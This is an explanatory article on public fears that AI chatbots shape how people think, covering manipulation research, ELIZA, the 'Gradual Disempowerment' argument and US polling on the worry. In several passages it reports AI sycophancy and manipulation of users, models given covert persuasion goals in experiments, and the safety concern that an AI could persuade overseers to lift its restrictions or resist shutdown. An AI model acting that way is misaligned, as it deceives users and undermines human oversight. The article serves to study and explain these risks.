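# Public fear that AI will influence how people think, and how that fear is received

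## What is the worry about AI and human thought?

The worry is that using artificial intelligence (AI) will change what people believe, want or notice, or make them reason less well, without their having chosen this. It mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from text and produce text. People ask these chatbots to explain the news, draft an apology, compare two mortgages or decide whether a friend was in the wrong. The answers come with a selection of facts, a tone and a framing that the users did not pick.

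Influence on thought means any change that using AI causes in what people believe, want or attend to, or in how they reason. Much of this influence is welcome. *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us*, from the newsletter onepercentrule, quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that when a colleague annoys him, he has Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, ask him questions about how the other person may be feeling. He says this helps him through the hard conversation that follows. People who worry about AI's influence therefore need to say which influence is bad, and they do not all give the same answer.

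### Four forms of the worry

The most familiar worry is that someone will deliberately use AI to persuade people. A company, a government or a paying customer can give a chatbot written instructions, which the user never sees, to favour a product, a party or a version of events.

People could lose thinking skills even if nobody is trying to influence them. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task, such as remembering or weighing evidence, to a tool, as people have long done with shopping lists and calculators. The fear is that an LLM can take over so many tasks at once, including judging arguments, that people stop practising that skill. A teacher who commented on the onepercentrule essay described exactly this problem, though from personal impression rather than measurement: students whose work looks fine until someone asks them to explain what they think.

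Another worry is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, and the attachment this feeds. According to onepercentrule, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto examined 1.5 million real conversations and found users who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives word for word and later regretted it, some of them saying "it wasn't me". Severe cases were rare, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or choices.

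The last form of the worry is that people's opinions and language may grow alike if millions of them consult the same few systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even an AI that only assists a writer suggests phrasings and nudges aesthetic choices. Each user could receive good advice, and the loss would be visible only across the population, as fewer different ideas.

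One of these fears can be justified without the others, and some of them conflict. An entirely honest chatbot could still leave its users out of practice at thinking. A sycophantic one tells a socialist and a libertarian that each is right, which should keep their opinions apart. Someone who believes that chatbots both flatter people and make them think more alike has to explain which effect is stronger, or on which subjects.

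### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Books, teachers and friends also influence how people think, so few people will be alarmed just to hear that chatbots do. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). They use "persuasion" as the general term for shaping a person's beliefs or actions in a way the person could in theory resist. AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people and does so with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Threats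 count as coercion, a separate category.

Their everyday example is a fitness coach who wants a client to exercise more. The coach can explain the proven health benefits. The client can look these up, ask questions and decide that they do not apply to a person with a bad knee. Or the coach can shame the client about their body. Either method may get the client to exercise, but shame can work whether or not the health claims are true, so checking the claims does not protect the client from it.

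A real coach may well do both in one session, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an earlier paper on the safety of AI systems that use language, gives the example of graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. By one philosopher's account, these pictures bypass rational decision-making, but it is not obvious that a health ministry manipulates anyone by printing them on cigarette packets.

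The DeepMind group also distinguishes process harm from outcome harm in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate. It does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a person who is persuaded by good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The distinction explains much of the disagreement over this subject. Sceptics who ask what damage chatbots have done are asking about outcomes, while many worried people object to the process and will not be reassured by evidence that people came to no harm.

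Two of the four fears fall outside this scheme, because skills can fade and many essays can start to sound the same without anyone being persuaded of anything.

### The argument in five steps

Put as strongly as possible, the worry is an argument:

1. People rely on AI for more and more of their reading, writing and deciding.
2. What the AI produces affects what they believe.
3. They do not notice the effect, or they notice it and do not correct it.
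4. The influence has a direction, which an owner, commercial pressure or the system itself sets.
5. The effects add up across society.

If all five hold, a handful of systems can move the opinions of whole populations, and nobody in those populations has agreed to it.

Researchers can test the claim about reliance today with surveys and usage records. They can also test the effect on belief, at least over one conversation. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that talking to an AI with an assigned side moved beliefs about public policy and investments more than reading static cards did. Helen King of Google DeepMind notes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026) that the behaviour came from a controlled laboratory setting and does not necessarily predict what happens outside it, a caution that applies to most work of this kind.

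It is harder to establish whether people notice. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that long conversations allow persuasion in small steps, some too small to notice. People cannot report unnoticed changes in a questionnaire, so researchers have to compare users with similar people who did not use the AI, over a period of months. Such studies are possible but slow and expensive, and the systems change while the research is under way.

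The claim about direction combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies in strength. Owners can set a direction, as Akbulut and colleagues showed by giving their model a covert goal. To find out whether owners do so in products on the market, auditors would need to put the same questions to many systems and look for a consistent lean. There is some evidence for commercial pressure. onepercentrule quotes the Anthropic study as finding that a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, sometimes favoured the answer with more potential to weaken the user's own judgement, although its makers had trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The idea of a system steering public opinion towards its own aims remains speculation.

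Most of the argument's claims about society as a whole are also untested. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, but no experiment has studied a whole society, and once nearly everyone uses AI, there is no unexposed group left for comparison. The effects might also cancel out. If one chatbot leans left, another leans right and a third agrees with everybody, the average opinion may hardly move. For persuasion, then, the last two steps of the argument depend on each other, because individual effects add up to little without a shared direction. Loss of skill accumulates without one, so a person can reject the idea that AI is secretly steering opinion and still have reason to worry.

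### From ELIZA to "Gradual Disempowerment"

The worry is about as old as the chatbot. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that Weizenbaum had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold typed conversations in ordinary English. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence according to a rule attached to that keyword, and put the parts into a stock frame. For example, it could answer a sentence that began "I am" by attaching the rest to "How long have you been". The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords, and users supplied the understanding themselves. His best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist who hears about a boat ride and replies "Tell me about boats" sounds purposeful, while anyone else would sound ignorant.

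Weizenbaum opened the paper by remarking that a program loses its magic once someone explains how it works. Yet some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. ELIZA showed how easily a machine could create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of judgement that deserved belief. Weizenbaum saw "a certain danger" in this, as people were increasingly basing important decisions on computer output.

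Ten years later Weizenbaum was alarmed. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The book's most famous story, quoted in Berry and Ciston (2024), is about his secretary. She had watched him work on ELIZA for months and surely knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes a similar scene at Stanford. A visiting computer scientist named Yershov confided his worries about his wife and children to a program of the same type, in front of onlookers, even though he knew it was a machine.

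These stories bear on the claim that people fail to correct for AI's influence, because both users knew they were talking to a program and confided in it anyway. But they are only anecdotes about confiding, and neither the secretary nor Yershov is known to have changed an opinion because of the program. Weizenbaum's larger fear was that people would defer to computers. As The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* sums it up, people would attribute feelings and thoughts to computers and then rank the machines' decisions above human intuition and needs.

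Writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have a different fear. Many plans for controlling a powerful AI rely on people who watch it, limit its access and switch it off if necessary. A system that cannot break its restrictions might persuade one of these people to lift them. *Alignment of Language Agents* describes the general problem as one in which the human wants to do one thing and the language agent wants the human to do another. The paper's definition of manipulation does not require intent. It depends on whether the agent's objective systematically rewards manipulation or the agent manipulates by mistake. On that definition, a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking could manipulate them without intending to. In September 2025, Google DeepMind updated its safety framework to cover both models that might block humans from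 shutting them down and models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs, as Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, buying and complaining. Less visibly, these systems need human labour and thought to run, so they cannot stray too far from what people need. If AI replaces that labour and thought, the paper argues, both kinds of control weaken, even if every machine does what its owner asked.

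Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about culture on evolution. For them, culture includes beliefs, practices, values, art and media, and consists of variants that compete to be copied. Some variants spread because they help people, as a recipe does by feeding them, and others because they exploit a weakness, as a destructive cult does. Until now every variant has needed human hosts. Useful variants therefore often did well because the communities that held them did well, while beliefs that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues say this protection is far from perfect, as history shows. People also guide culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and content moderation.

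Earlier technologies such as the printing press changed how culture travelled, but people still had to write the pamphlets, read them and pass them on. AI could in time take over each of those roles. This could happen without anyone imposing it, because AI offers patience and affection that many people cannot get from anyone else, and it makes stories and songs cheaply and to personal taste. As more of public conversation runs through AI, avoiding it also becomes a greater disadvantage. Societies have not yet had time to develop what the paper calls cultural antibodies, like the wariness people eventually learned towards spam email.

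Two things then change. The first is what spreads, because variants gain an advantage if AI systems can easily understand them and pass them on, whether or not they benefit people. The paper's early example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile character that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the coverage entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small, so the example is evidence that the loop exists but not that it is dangerous.

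The other change is that software can generate and test slogans, conspiracy theories and moral doctrines far faster than people can. It can also search for psychological weak spots, the way recommendation algorithms already search for whatever keeps people scrolling. This part of the argument does not depend on machines becoming the audience, because a culture that still selects for human appeal could produce things that are very attractive and very bad for people faster than anyone learns to resist them.

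Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, human culture flourishes but no longer matters much. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose traditional art and ties between tribes have benefited from modern tools while their cultures remain marginal within the surrounding states. They do not call this outcome obviously bad in itself, but people would have lost the means to correct things if they went wrong. In the worse outcome, most cultural activity takes place between machines, and an ideology hostile to human beings no longer dies out when it destroys its human followers, because it does not need them to survive.

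The argument is weakest in its move from AI assisting people to AI replacing them. As long as people decide what they read, watch and pay for, variants still have to win them over, and the old limit holds to some extent. Kulveit and colleagues reply that winning people over was never the same as doing them good, and that the old limit worked slowly, through the failure of whole communities over long periods. That is a fair reply about where the protection came from, but it doesn't establish how far the replacement will go. The paper describes a mechanism and a direction, but gives no measurement or date.

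## How many people share the worry, and how does it rank among fears about AI?

About half of American adults expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and about six in ten see a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. These questions concern lost abilities. The main American polls of 2025 and 2026 have much less on hidden persuasion, flattery or opinions becoming more alike, so no single number measures the whole worry. Its rank among fears about AI is also hard to determine. The most common reason Americans give in their own words for seeing high risks is that AI erodes human skills and connections. When people rate a list of fears instead, those related to influence rank anywhere from first to fifteenth.

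### What Americans expect AI to do to human abilities

The most useful survey is *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation that takes no policy positions. Pew questioned 5,023 US adults from June 9 to 15, 2025, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. It recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. The overall response rate is only 3%, because most people decline to join the panel or later leave it. Pew weights the answers to match the population on education, party and other traits, but weighting cannot fully correct for attitudes that might put people off surveys, such as distrust of technology.

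The researchers asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in society" would make people better or worse at four things:

| Ability | Worse | Better | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think creatively | 53% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Form meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Make difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Solve problems | 38% | 29% | 15% | 17% |

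Pessimists outnumber optimists in every row of the table. The ratio is ten to one on relationships and closer to four to three on problem-solving. On difficult decisions, the ability most closely related to being steered by AI, as many people gave a neutral or unsure answer as a pessimistic one. Some of the optimism about problem-solving may come from an ambiguity in the question, which does not specify whether people have a chatbot at hand. A person may well solve more problems than before with one, but fewer without it.

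Another question in the survey removes the ambiguity by asking how concerned people were that "people's ability to do things on their own" would get worse because of AI use. Fifty-one percent were extremely or very concerned, and another 31% were somewhat concerned. Only 21% were extremely or very concerned that people would miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI.

Younger adults worry more than older ones. Among people under 30, 61% expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over. For relationships, the figures are 58% and 40%. Older people were more likely to answer "not sure", which explains some of the gap, but the pattern still suggests that the worry isn't mainly older people's unease about new technology. Adults under 30 are also about twice as likely as those over 65 to have heard a lot about AI.

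Young adults are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on education and skills, and their use of AI does not by itself explain why. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In June and July 2026, the centre asked 1,320 adults what impact AI would have on "education and skill-development" over the next ten years. Among people aged 18 to 29, 51% expected a negative impact, compared with 29% of those over 65. Yet the heaviest users of AI were the most hopeful group, with 44% expecting a positive impact and 31% a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 49% expected a negative impact. Heavy use may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it.

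Kennedy and colleagues also asked the 57% of their sample who rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high to give the main reason in their own words. The largest group, 27%, wrote about the erosion of human abilities and connections, for example that AI would make people lazy or less able to think creatively or critically. Another 18% mentioned the accuracy of information, 17% the difficulty of controlling AI, and 11% its use for crime and other harmful purposes. One schoolteacher argued that children need to go through the struggle of real learning, and feared they would pass the hard part to a machine. A woman in her thirties thought that much of humanity looks for the easiest path, and that people form their character by overcoming obstacles.

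These answers are better evidence of what is on people's minds than answers to a prompted question, because nobody had suggested the reason to them. A little over a quarter of the 57% gave this reason, which is about 15% of all adults. By comparison, 51% said they were highly concerned about lost abilities when Kennedy and colleagues put the idea to them. The 15% slightly overstates the worry about thinking, since the category also includes people who fear only for friendships and family life, so perhaps one in seven Americans raises that worry unprompted as a main reason for thinking AI risky.

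In the same survey, three-quarters of people want AI to play some role in forecasting the weather, but 73% want it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 60% want it to play none in decisions about how to govern the country. People evidently accept computers for heavy calculation but not for questions of conviction, which fits a concern about process harm. Still, 73% would let AI help at least a little with their own daily activities, and 61% would like more control over how it is used in their lives.

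Many people also doubt that they could recognise AI-made content. While 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by AI or a person, 53% had little or no confidence that they could. This concern differs slightly from the fear of unnoticed influence, since a person can know that a chatbot wrote something and still absorb its slant. But people who cannot identify the source have less reason to be on guard.

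### How the worry ranks against jobs, bias and other fears

Finding out whether people care more about human abilities than about their jobs requires measuring both concerns on one scale, which a poll about abilities alone does not do. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools and studies on reasoning, measured different fears about AI on one scale. According to *Study Report* by Travis M., its researchers searched the internet for common concerns about AI, chose 16 and showed them in random order to 403 people in the United States. Participants rated each concern from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

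AI misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, and job loss fourth. The rest, in order, were concentration of power, autonomous weapons, ceding control to AI, ideological bias, plagiarism, discrimination, inequality, secret use of AI, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), low-quality content, relationships with AIs, and the possibility that AI itself suffers.

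The top two items both concern influence, but their definitions make the result weaker evidence of the worry than the ranking suggests. The second item covered AI used "to perpetrate scams or to manipulate individual people", and its examples included cloned voices, phishing and highly personalised marketing emails. Somebody who fears that a criminal will imitate their daughter's voice on the telephone would give it the same high score as somebody who fears that a chatbot will gradually change their politics. The misinformation item was about deepfakes and swarms of bots that pretend to be human. Such false content can change beliefs, but much of the worry is about ordinary answers from a chatbot that the user has chosen to consult.

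The item on handing over decisions ranked seventh. It described AI taking over more and more of society's functions and leaving people with less agency, which is closer to the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* than to the fear that individuals will forget how to think. Ideological bias, which would make AI influence people in a particular direction, ranked eighth. None of the 16 items was about losing the ability to think, the fear that Pew's respondents volunteered most often, so the study cannot show where it would have ranked.

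Relationships with AIs ranked fifteenth, although half of Pew's sample expected AI to damage people's ability to form relationships. But the Clearer Thinking item concerned bonds with AI companions, which a participant might associate with a few lonely strangers, while Pew asked about everyone's relationships with other people. Relationships with AIs still scored above 2, "somewhat concerned", on average, as did every other concern except AI suffering.

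Small differences in this ranking mean little because, as Travis M. notes, many neighbouring items have overlapping confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true averages probably lie. The first three concerns rank clearly above those from fifth place down, and AI suffering ranks clearly below everything else, but the results don't establish that people fear ideological bias more than plagiarism. People who worried about one item also tended to worry about the rest. The average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. To a large extent, then, people seem to have a general level of unease about AI that affects how they rate each concern.

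Clearer Thinking also tested whether more information would frighten people. About half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the others read a longer description with examples. The average score was 0.14 points higher with the longer version on the scale from 0 to 4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that vivid examples did not produce the concern, which gives slightly more reason to trust the ranking.

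The sample is the main limitation. The study recruited its 403 volunteers through Positly, Clearer Thinking's online recruitment platform, rather than drawing them at random from the population. Nearly three-quarters claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, and only one claimed none. Their answers can show roughly which fears go together and which stand out, but they are a poor basis for estimating what percentage of Americans hold each fear.

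A larger news poll also compares fears about AI, and it includes the item that Clearer Thinking left out. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in an October ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. 62% saw a high risk of "people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI", followed by 54% for economic inequality and 33% for human extinction.

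This makes the loss of independent judgement a mainstream fear, only three points behind unemployment and almost twice as common as the fear of extinction. The age pattern resembles Pew's, with 67% of people under 50 rating the risk as high. Political groups also share the fear fairly evenly, with 68% of Democrats, 63% of independents and 55% of Republicans seeing a high risk. The parties differ far more on inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans rate as a high risk.

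### The public mood in 2026

These fears are part of a broader unease about AI. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share answering "more concerned than excited" rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed close to that level, at 50% in 2025.

Other pollsters have found opinion growing more negative since then. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, found that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points, while the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so some of these pessimists had previously been undecided. More people, 64%, expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from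 54%. That question is probably the closest Quinnipiac came to asking about the worry over thinking skills.

Views of AI were steadier in the Annenberg surveys. In February and March 2026, 42% of 1,330 adults expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative. By June and July the figure was 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose from 49% to 61% over the same period, so Americans can evidently become much more opposed to one consequence of AI without changing their minds about AI overall.

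Polls agree most closely on the share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly. It was 63% in a February survey of 5,119 adults, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 65% in a poll YouGov (2026) conducted for The Economist at the end of May. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 64% in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults in that poll also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a poll published in September, in which most Americans wanted AI development to slow down but not stop, and most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

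Answers about speed and control may or may not reflect worry about AI's influence on human thought. A truck driver in the Associated Press story was afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. Another interviewee expected people to overuse AI, lose personal connections and become lazy. A general poll counts both as concerned without recording why.

Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that half of them were worried about AI, as were 48% of those who used it daily. Thirty percent were angry about it, up from 19% in late 2024. The researchers set quotas and weighted the answers to resemble the population, but the sample was not random, so the changes between their surveys are more reliable than the exact percentages.

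The oddest of these changes is that Republicans now have more confidence than Democrats in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were, while the national figure stayed at 46%. Donald Trump's return to the presidency and his opposition to slowing AI down may explain some of this, though the survey does not test it.

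It is less clear that worry has become partisan, because polls conflict. Clearer Thinking found no link between political views and overall concern in October 2025. A year later, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast. When YouGov asked a similar question at the end of May, the parties were five points apart. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favoured strict regulation.

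Many people use AI despite distrusting it. In the Quinnipiac survey, 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier, and 15% had asked it for personal advice. Yet 76% thought they could trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever. This distrust bears on the argument that people fail to correct for AI's influence, because it might protect them if they act on it when an answer sounds convincing. A survey of attitudes cannot show whether they do.

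### How the wording changes the answer

Two polls taken about a week apart show how much the share of people concerned about AI can depend on the question. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people how concerned they were about AI, with four answers from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all", and 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Between March 31 and April 2, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to select all the words that described how they felt about advances in AI. Only 47% chose "concerned", while 54% chose "cautious" and 38% "skeptical".

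Reported concern fell by nearly half in a week because the two polls measured it differently. Quinnipiac asked only how concerned people were, so someone with a mild reservation would be counted as "somewhat concerned", the answer 42% gave. YouGov let the same person choose "cautious" instead. The samples and interview methods also differed, but the eight in ten Americans reported as concerned about AI still include many who would not have chosen that word themselves.

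Poll results also depend on whether people can choose a middle option. In October 2026, ABC News reported that 57% of Americans considered AI bad for society and 42% considered it good. That summer, the Annenberg Public Policy Center had let people answer that positive and negative effects would be equal, and 35% did so, while 39% gave a negative answer and 18% a positive one. The two questions were not identical, and some opinions may have changed between the polls, but the comparison suggests that many people in the middle lean towards "good" if they have to choose. Leaving out the middle option can therefore raise the share of people who call AI bad and more than double the share who call it good.

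Hardly any of these questions mention influence on thought. The manipulation item in the Clearer Thinking study comes closest, but it combines manipulation with fraud. The Annenberg surveys asked about 13 areas of life, from medical research to household bills, but none concerned persuasion or independent thinking. Privacy drew the most negative answers, at 69%, and the accuracy of online news drew 51%. A person could have answered negatively on both without ever wondering whether a chatbot was changing their opinions. All of these surveys questioned people in the United States, so their percentages don't measure world opinion.

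Even the two questions closest to the worry produced quite different totals. In June 2025, 40% of Pew's sample thought AI would make people worse at making difficult decisions. In October 2026, 62% of the ABC sample saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Sixteen months of news about AI may account for some of the difference, but the questions also differed. Pew asked for a prediction about people in general, and another 40% of its respondents chose one of the two answers that avoided taking a side. ABC asked about a risk, which can be high even if the bad outcome is not the most likely one. It also invited people to imagine making decisions without AI. Someone who expects people to decide well with AI but badly when it is unavailable could consistently give Pew the optimistic answer and ABC the worried one.

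## Do people fear for their own minds or for other people's?

People fear mostly for other people's minds, although a good many chatbot users admit to problems of their own. Pew asked what AI would do to people's creativity, and ABC News asked about people losing the ability to make decisions, so respondents could predict bad outcomes without including themselves. Pollsters who have asked about both have usually found Americans more pessimistic about other people than about themselves.

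### The third-person effect

Communication researchers have studied this kind of gap for decades. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, Davison (1983) proposed that people exposed to a persuasive message expect it to affect others, the "third persons", more than themselves, and that they may act on that expectation. For example, officials might ban a pamphlet because they believe it will change many minds, even if it has changed none. Davison thought this might help explain the fear of heretical propaganda.

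In *The Third Person Effect*, Monck quotes one of Davison's examples, from two American surveys in 1945. Nearly four in five respondents in each survey said the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitude to Jews in the United States. In one of the surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse. Both answers could be right, even though they look inconsistent, because the remaining fifth of the population is still many people.

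Researchers usually measure the effect by subtracting one rating from another. *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect* (Chen and Chiu, 2026) defines the gap as the perceived influence on others minus the perceived influence on oneself. Someone who rates a message's influence on others at 5 out of 7 and on themselves at 2 has a gap of 3. A negative score would mean that the person thinks they are more easily influenced than others.

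A person who says AI influences others more than it influences them may be right, because some people are harder to sway. But across a representative sample, the average ratings for self and others should be about equal if everyone is accurate, since each person is one of the "others" to everyone else. A clear gap between the averages means that people misjudge themselves, other people or both, but we can't tell which from the gap alone. This reasoning doesn't apply to the percentage of people who say others are more affected. If a chatbot badly misled one person in ten and left the rest alone, nine in ten could truthfully say that it affects other people more than it affects them.

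People who think propaganda sways others but not themselves should be more likely to support restrictions, because they still have to live with how others vote and what they buy. They would prefer limiting the spread of propaganda to learning to resist it, which would seem pointless to them. *The Third-Person Effect* (1999), a nationwide telephone survey of 721 adults on perceptions of the media, found robust support for this gap between perceived effects on others and on oneself. Other researchers have linked the gap to people's willingness to censor advertisements for cigarettes, alcohol and gambling. That link is hard to interpret, because anyone who thinks an advertisement harms others has a reason to restrict it, however well they think they would resist it themselves.

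### What AI users report about themselves

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a survey of 1,505 American adults, including 1,163 LLM users, that Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center ran from May 14 to 18, 2026. The survey asked all the adults about the future of their fellow humans, and the LLM users about the effects of AI on themselves. The table sets these answers side by side. Its figures on how AI will affect other people's creativity and decisions come from Pew's June 2025 survey, and the rest come from Elon's.

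| Ability | Adults' outlook for people in general | Users' reports about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | 55% not confident people will keep it, 15% confident | 8% worsened, 42% improved |
| Motivation | 46% not confident people will keep it, 15% confident | 5% worsened, 52% improved |
| Creativity | 53% expect worse, 16% better | 8% worsened, 45% improved |
| Making decisions | 40% expect worse, 19% better | 6% worsened, 39% improved |

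In every row, pessimists about people in general outnumber optimists, and far more users report an improvement in themselves than a decline. The third-person effect would predict this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive.

The two columns cover different groups. All adults gave their outlook for other people, including those who avoid AI and may well think worse of it. This difference cannot explain the whole gap in critical thinking. About 65% of adults had used an LLM in the past week. Even if all of the remaining 35% lacked confidence in other people, about three in ten users would also have to lack it for the total to reach 55%, yet only 8% of users said their own critical thinking had got worse.

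The questions also differ. A person who is "not confident" that people will keep an ability may be unsure rather than expect them to lose it. The questions about motivation differ even more, since the one about other people covered their sense of purpose and the one about users covered their motivation to learn new skills. Adults were also predicting the future, while users were describing their experience so far. A student could truthfully report that a chatbot has sharpened her arguments this year and still doubt that her generation will argue well in 2040. Some users may have given AI up because they felt it was making them stupid, and the second column would not include them.

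*Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's summary of its own data, overstates the pessimism the data show. It says nearly two-thirds of adults think AI is likely to seriously diminish humans' "sense of purpose, agency and thinking". The 64% behind this claim chose one of two statements about purpose and meaning, and neither statement mentioned thinking.

Some users reported being affected themselves. Thirty-nine percent said they were growing too dependent on LLMs for answers instead of thinking for themselves, 22% had at times felt manipulated by one, and 51% had felt lazy or taken easy shortcuts at least some of the time. Some of these people must also be among the large group reporting benefits. This need not be a contradiction, since the same person can use a chatbot to find a flaw in their reasoning and to write a whole report for them.

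These admissions have not clearly become more common. In early 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) found that 33% of LLM users felt they were becoming too dependent on LLMs and 21% had felt manipulated. But the survey covered only 500 users and asked only half of them some of the questions. The margin of error for each half was at least seven points, so the rise in felt dependence could be due to chance.

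The 22% who had felt manipulated are the closest measure in these polls of how many people think AI has steered them. The figure could be too low, because people can't report manipulation they didn't notice. It could also be too high, if some users were thinking of a chatbot that flattered them clumsily or kept insisting on a wrong answer.

### Comparisons that use the same question

A few pollsters have asked people about themselves and about others in nearly the same words, but about AI's effects in general rather than its effects on how people think. According to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 38% of 1,001 registered voters in April 2026 thought AI hurt people's daily lives and 33% thought it helped. For their own lives, 30% thought it hurt and 26% thought it helped, so the gap between harm and help was almost the same. More saw no difference to their own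 lives (43%) than to people's lives in general (28%). These voters thought AI had less effect, good or bad, on them than on other people.

When pollsters leave out the middle option, people are more optimistic about AI's effect on themselves than on society. In the ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, as The Pulse of NH reported it, 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for themselves. Participants in the Clearer Thinking study also worried more for society than for themselves. But people do fear for themselves to some extent. In its February 2026 survey, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that more adults expected AI to have a negative impact on them personally than a positive one.

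The same pattern appears in fears about jobs. According to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 69% of employed respondents were not especially worried about losing their own. These views could both be right, since a country can lose millions of jobs while most workers keep theirs. People may therefore be gloomier about others' thinking than their own for reasons that have little to do with minds or persuasion in particular.

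### How people expect others to use AI

*Fears about AI-mediated communication* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares people's views of themselves and others more cleanly, but it measures expected use rather than influence. It covers tools that alter a person's messages to others, for example by rewriting text or changing how someone looks on a video call. In the first study, a representative sample of 477 people in the UK rated how likely they and others were to use six such tools, from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely"). The average was 3.73 for others and 2.80 for themselves.

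Those participants answered both questions together, so some may have wanted to look good compared with everyone else. The second study, with 765 Americans, avoided this by asking each person to rate either their own use or other people's, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap remained, at 71 for other people and 40 for oneself.

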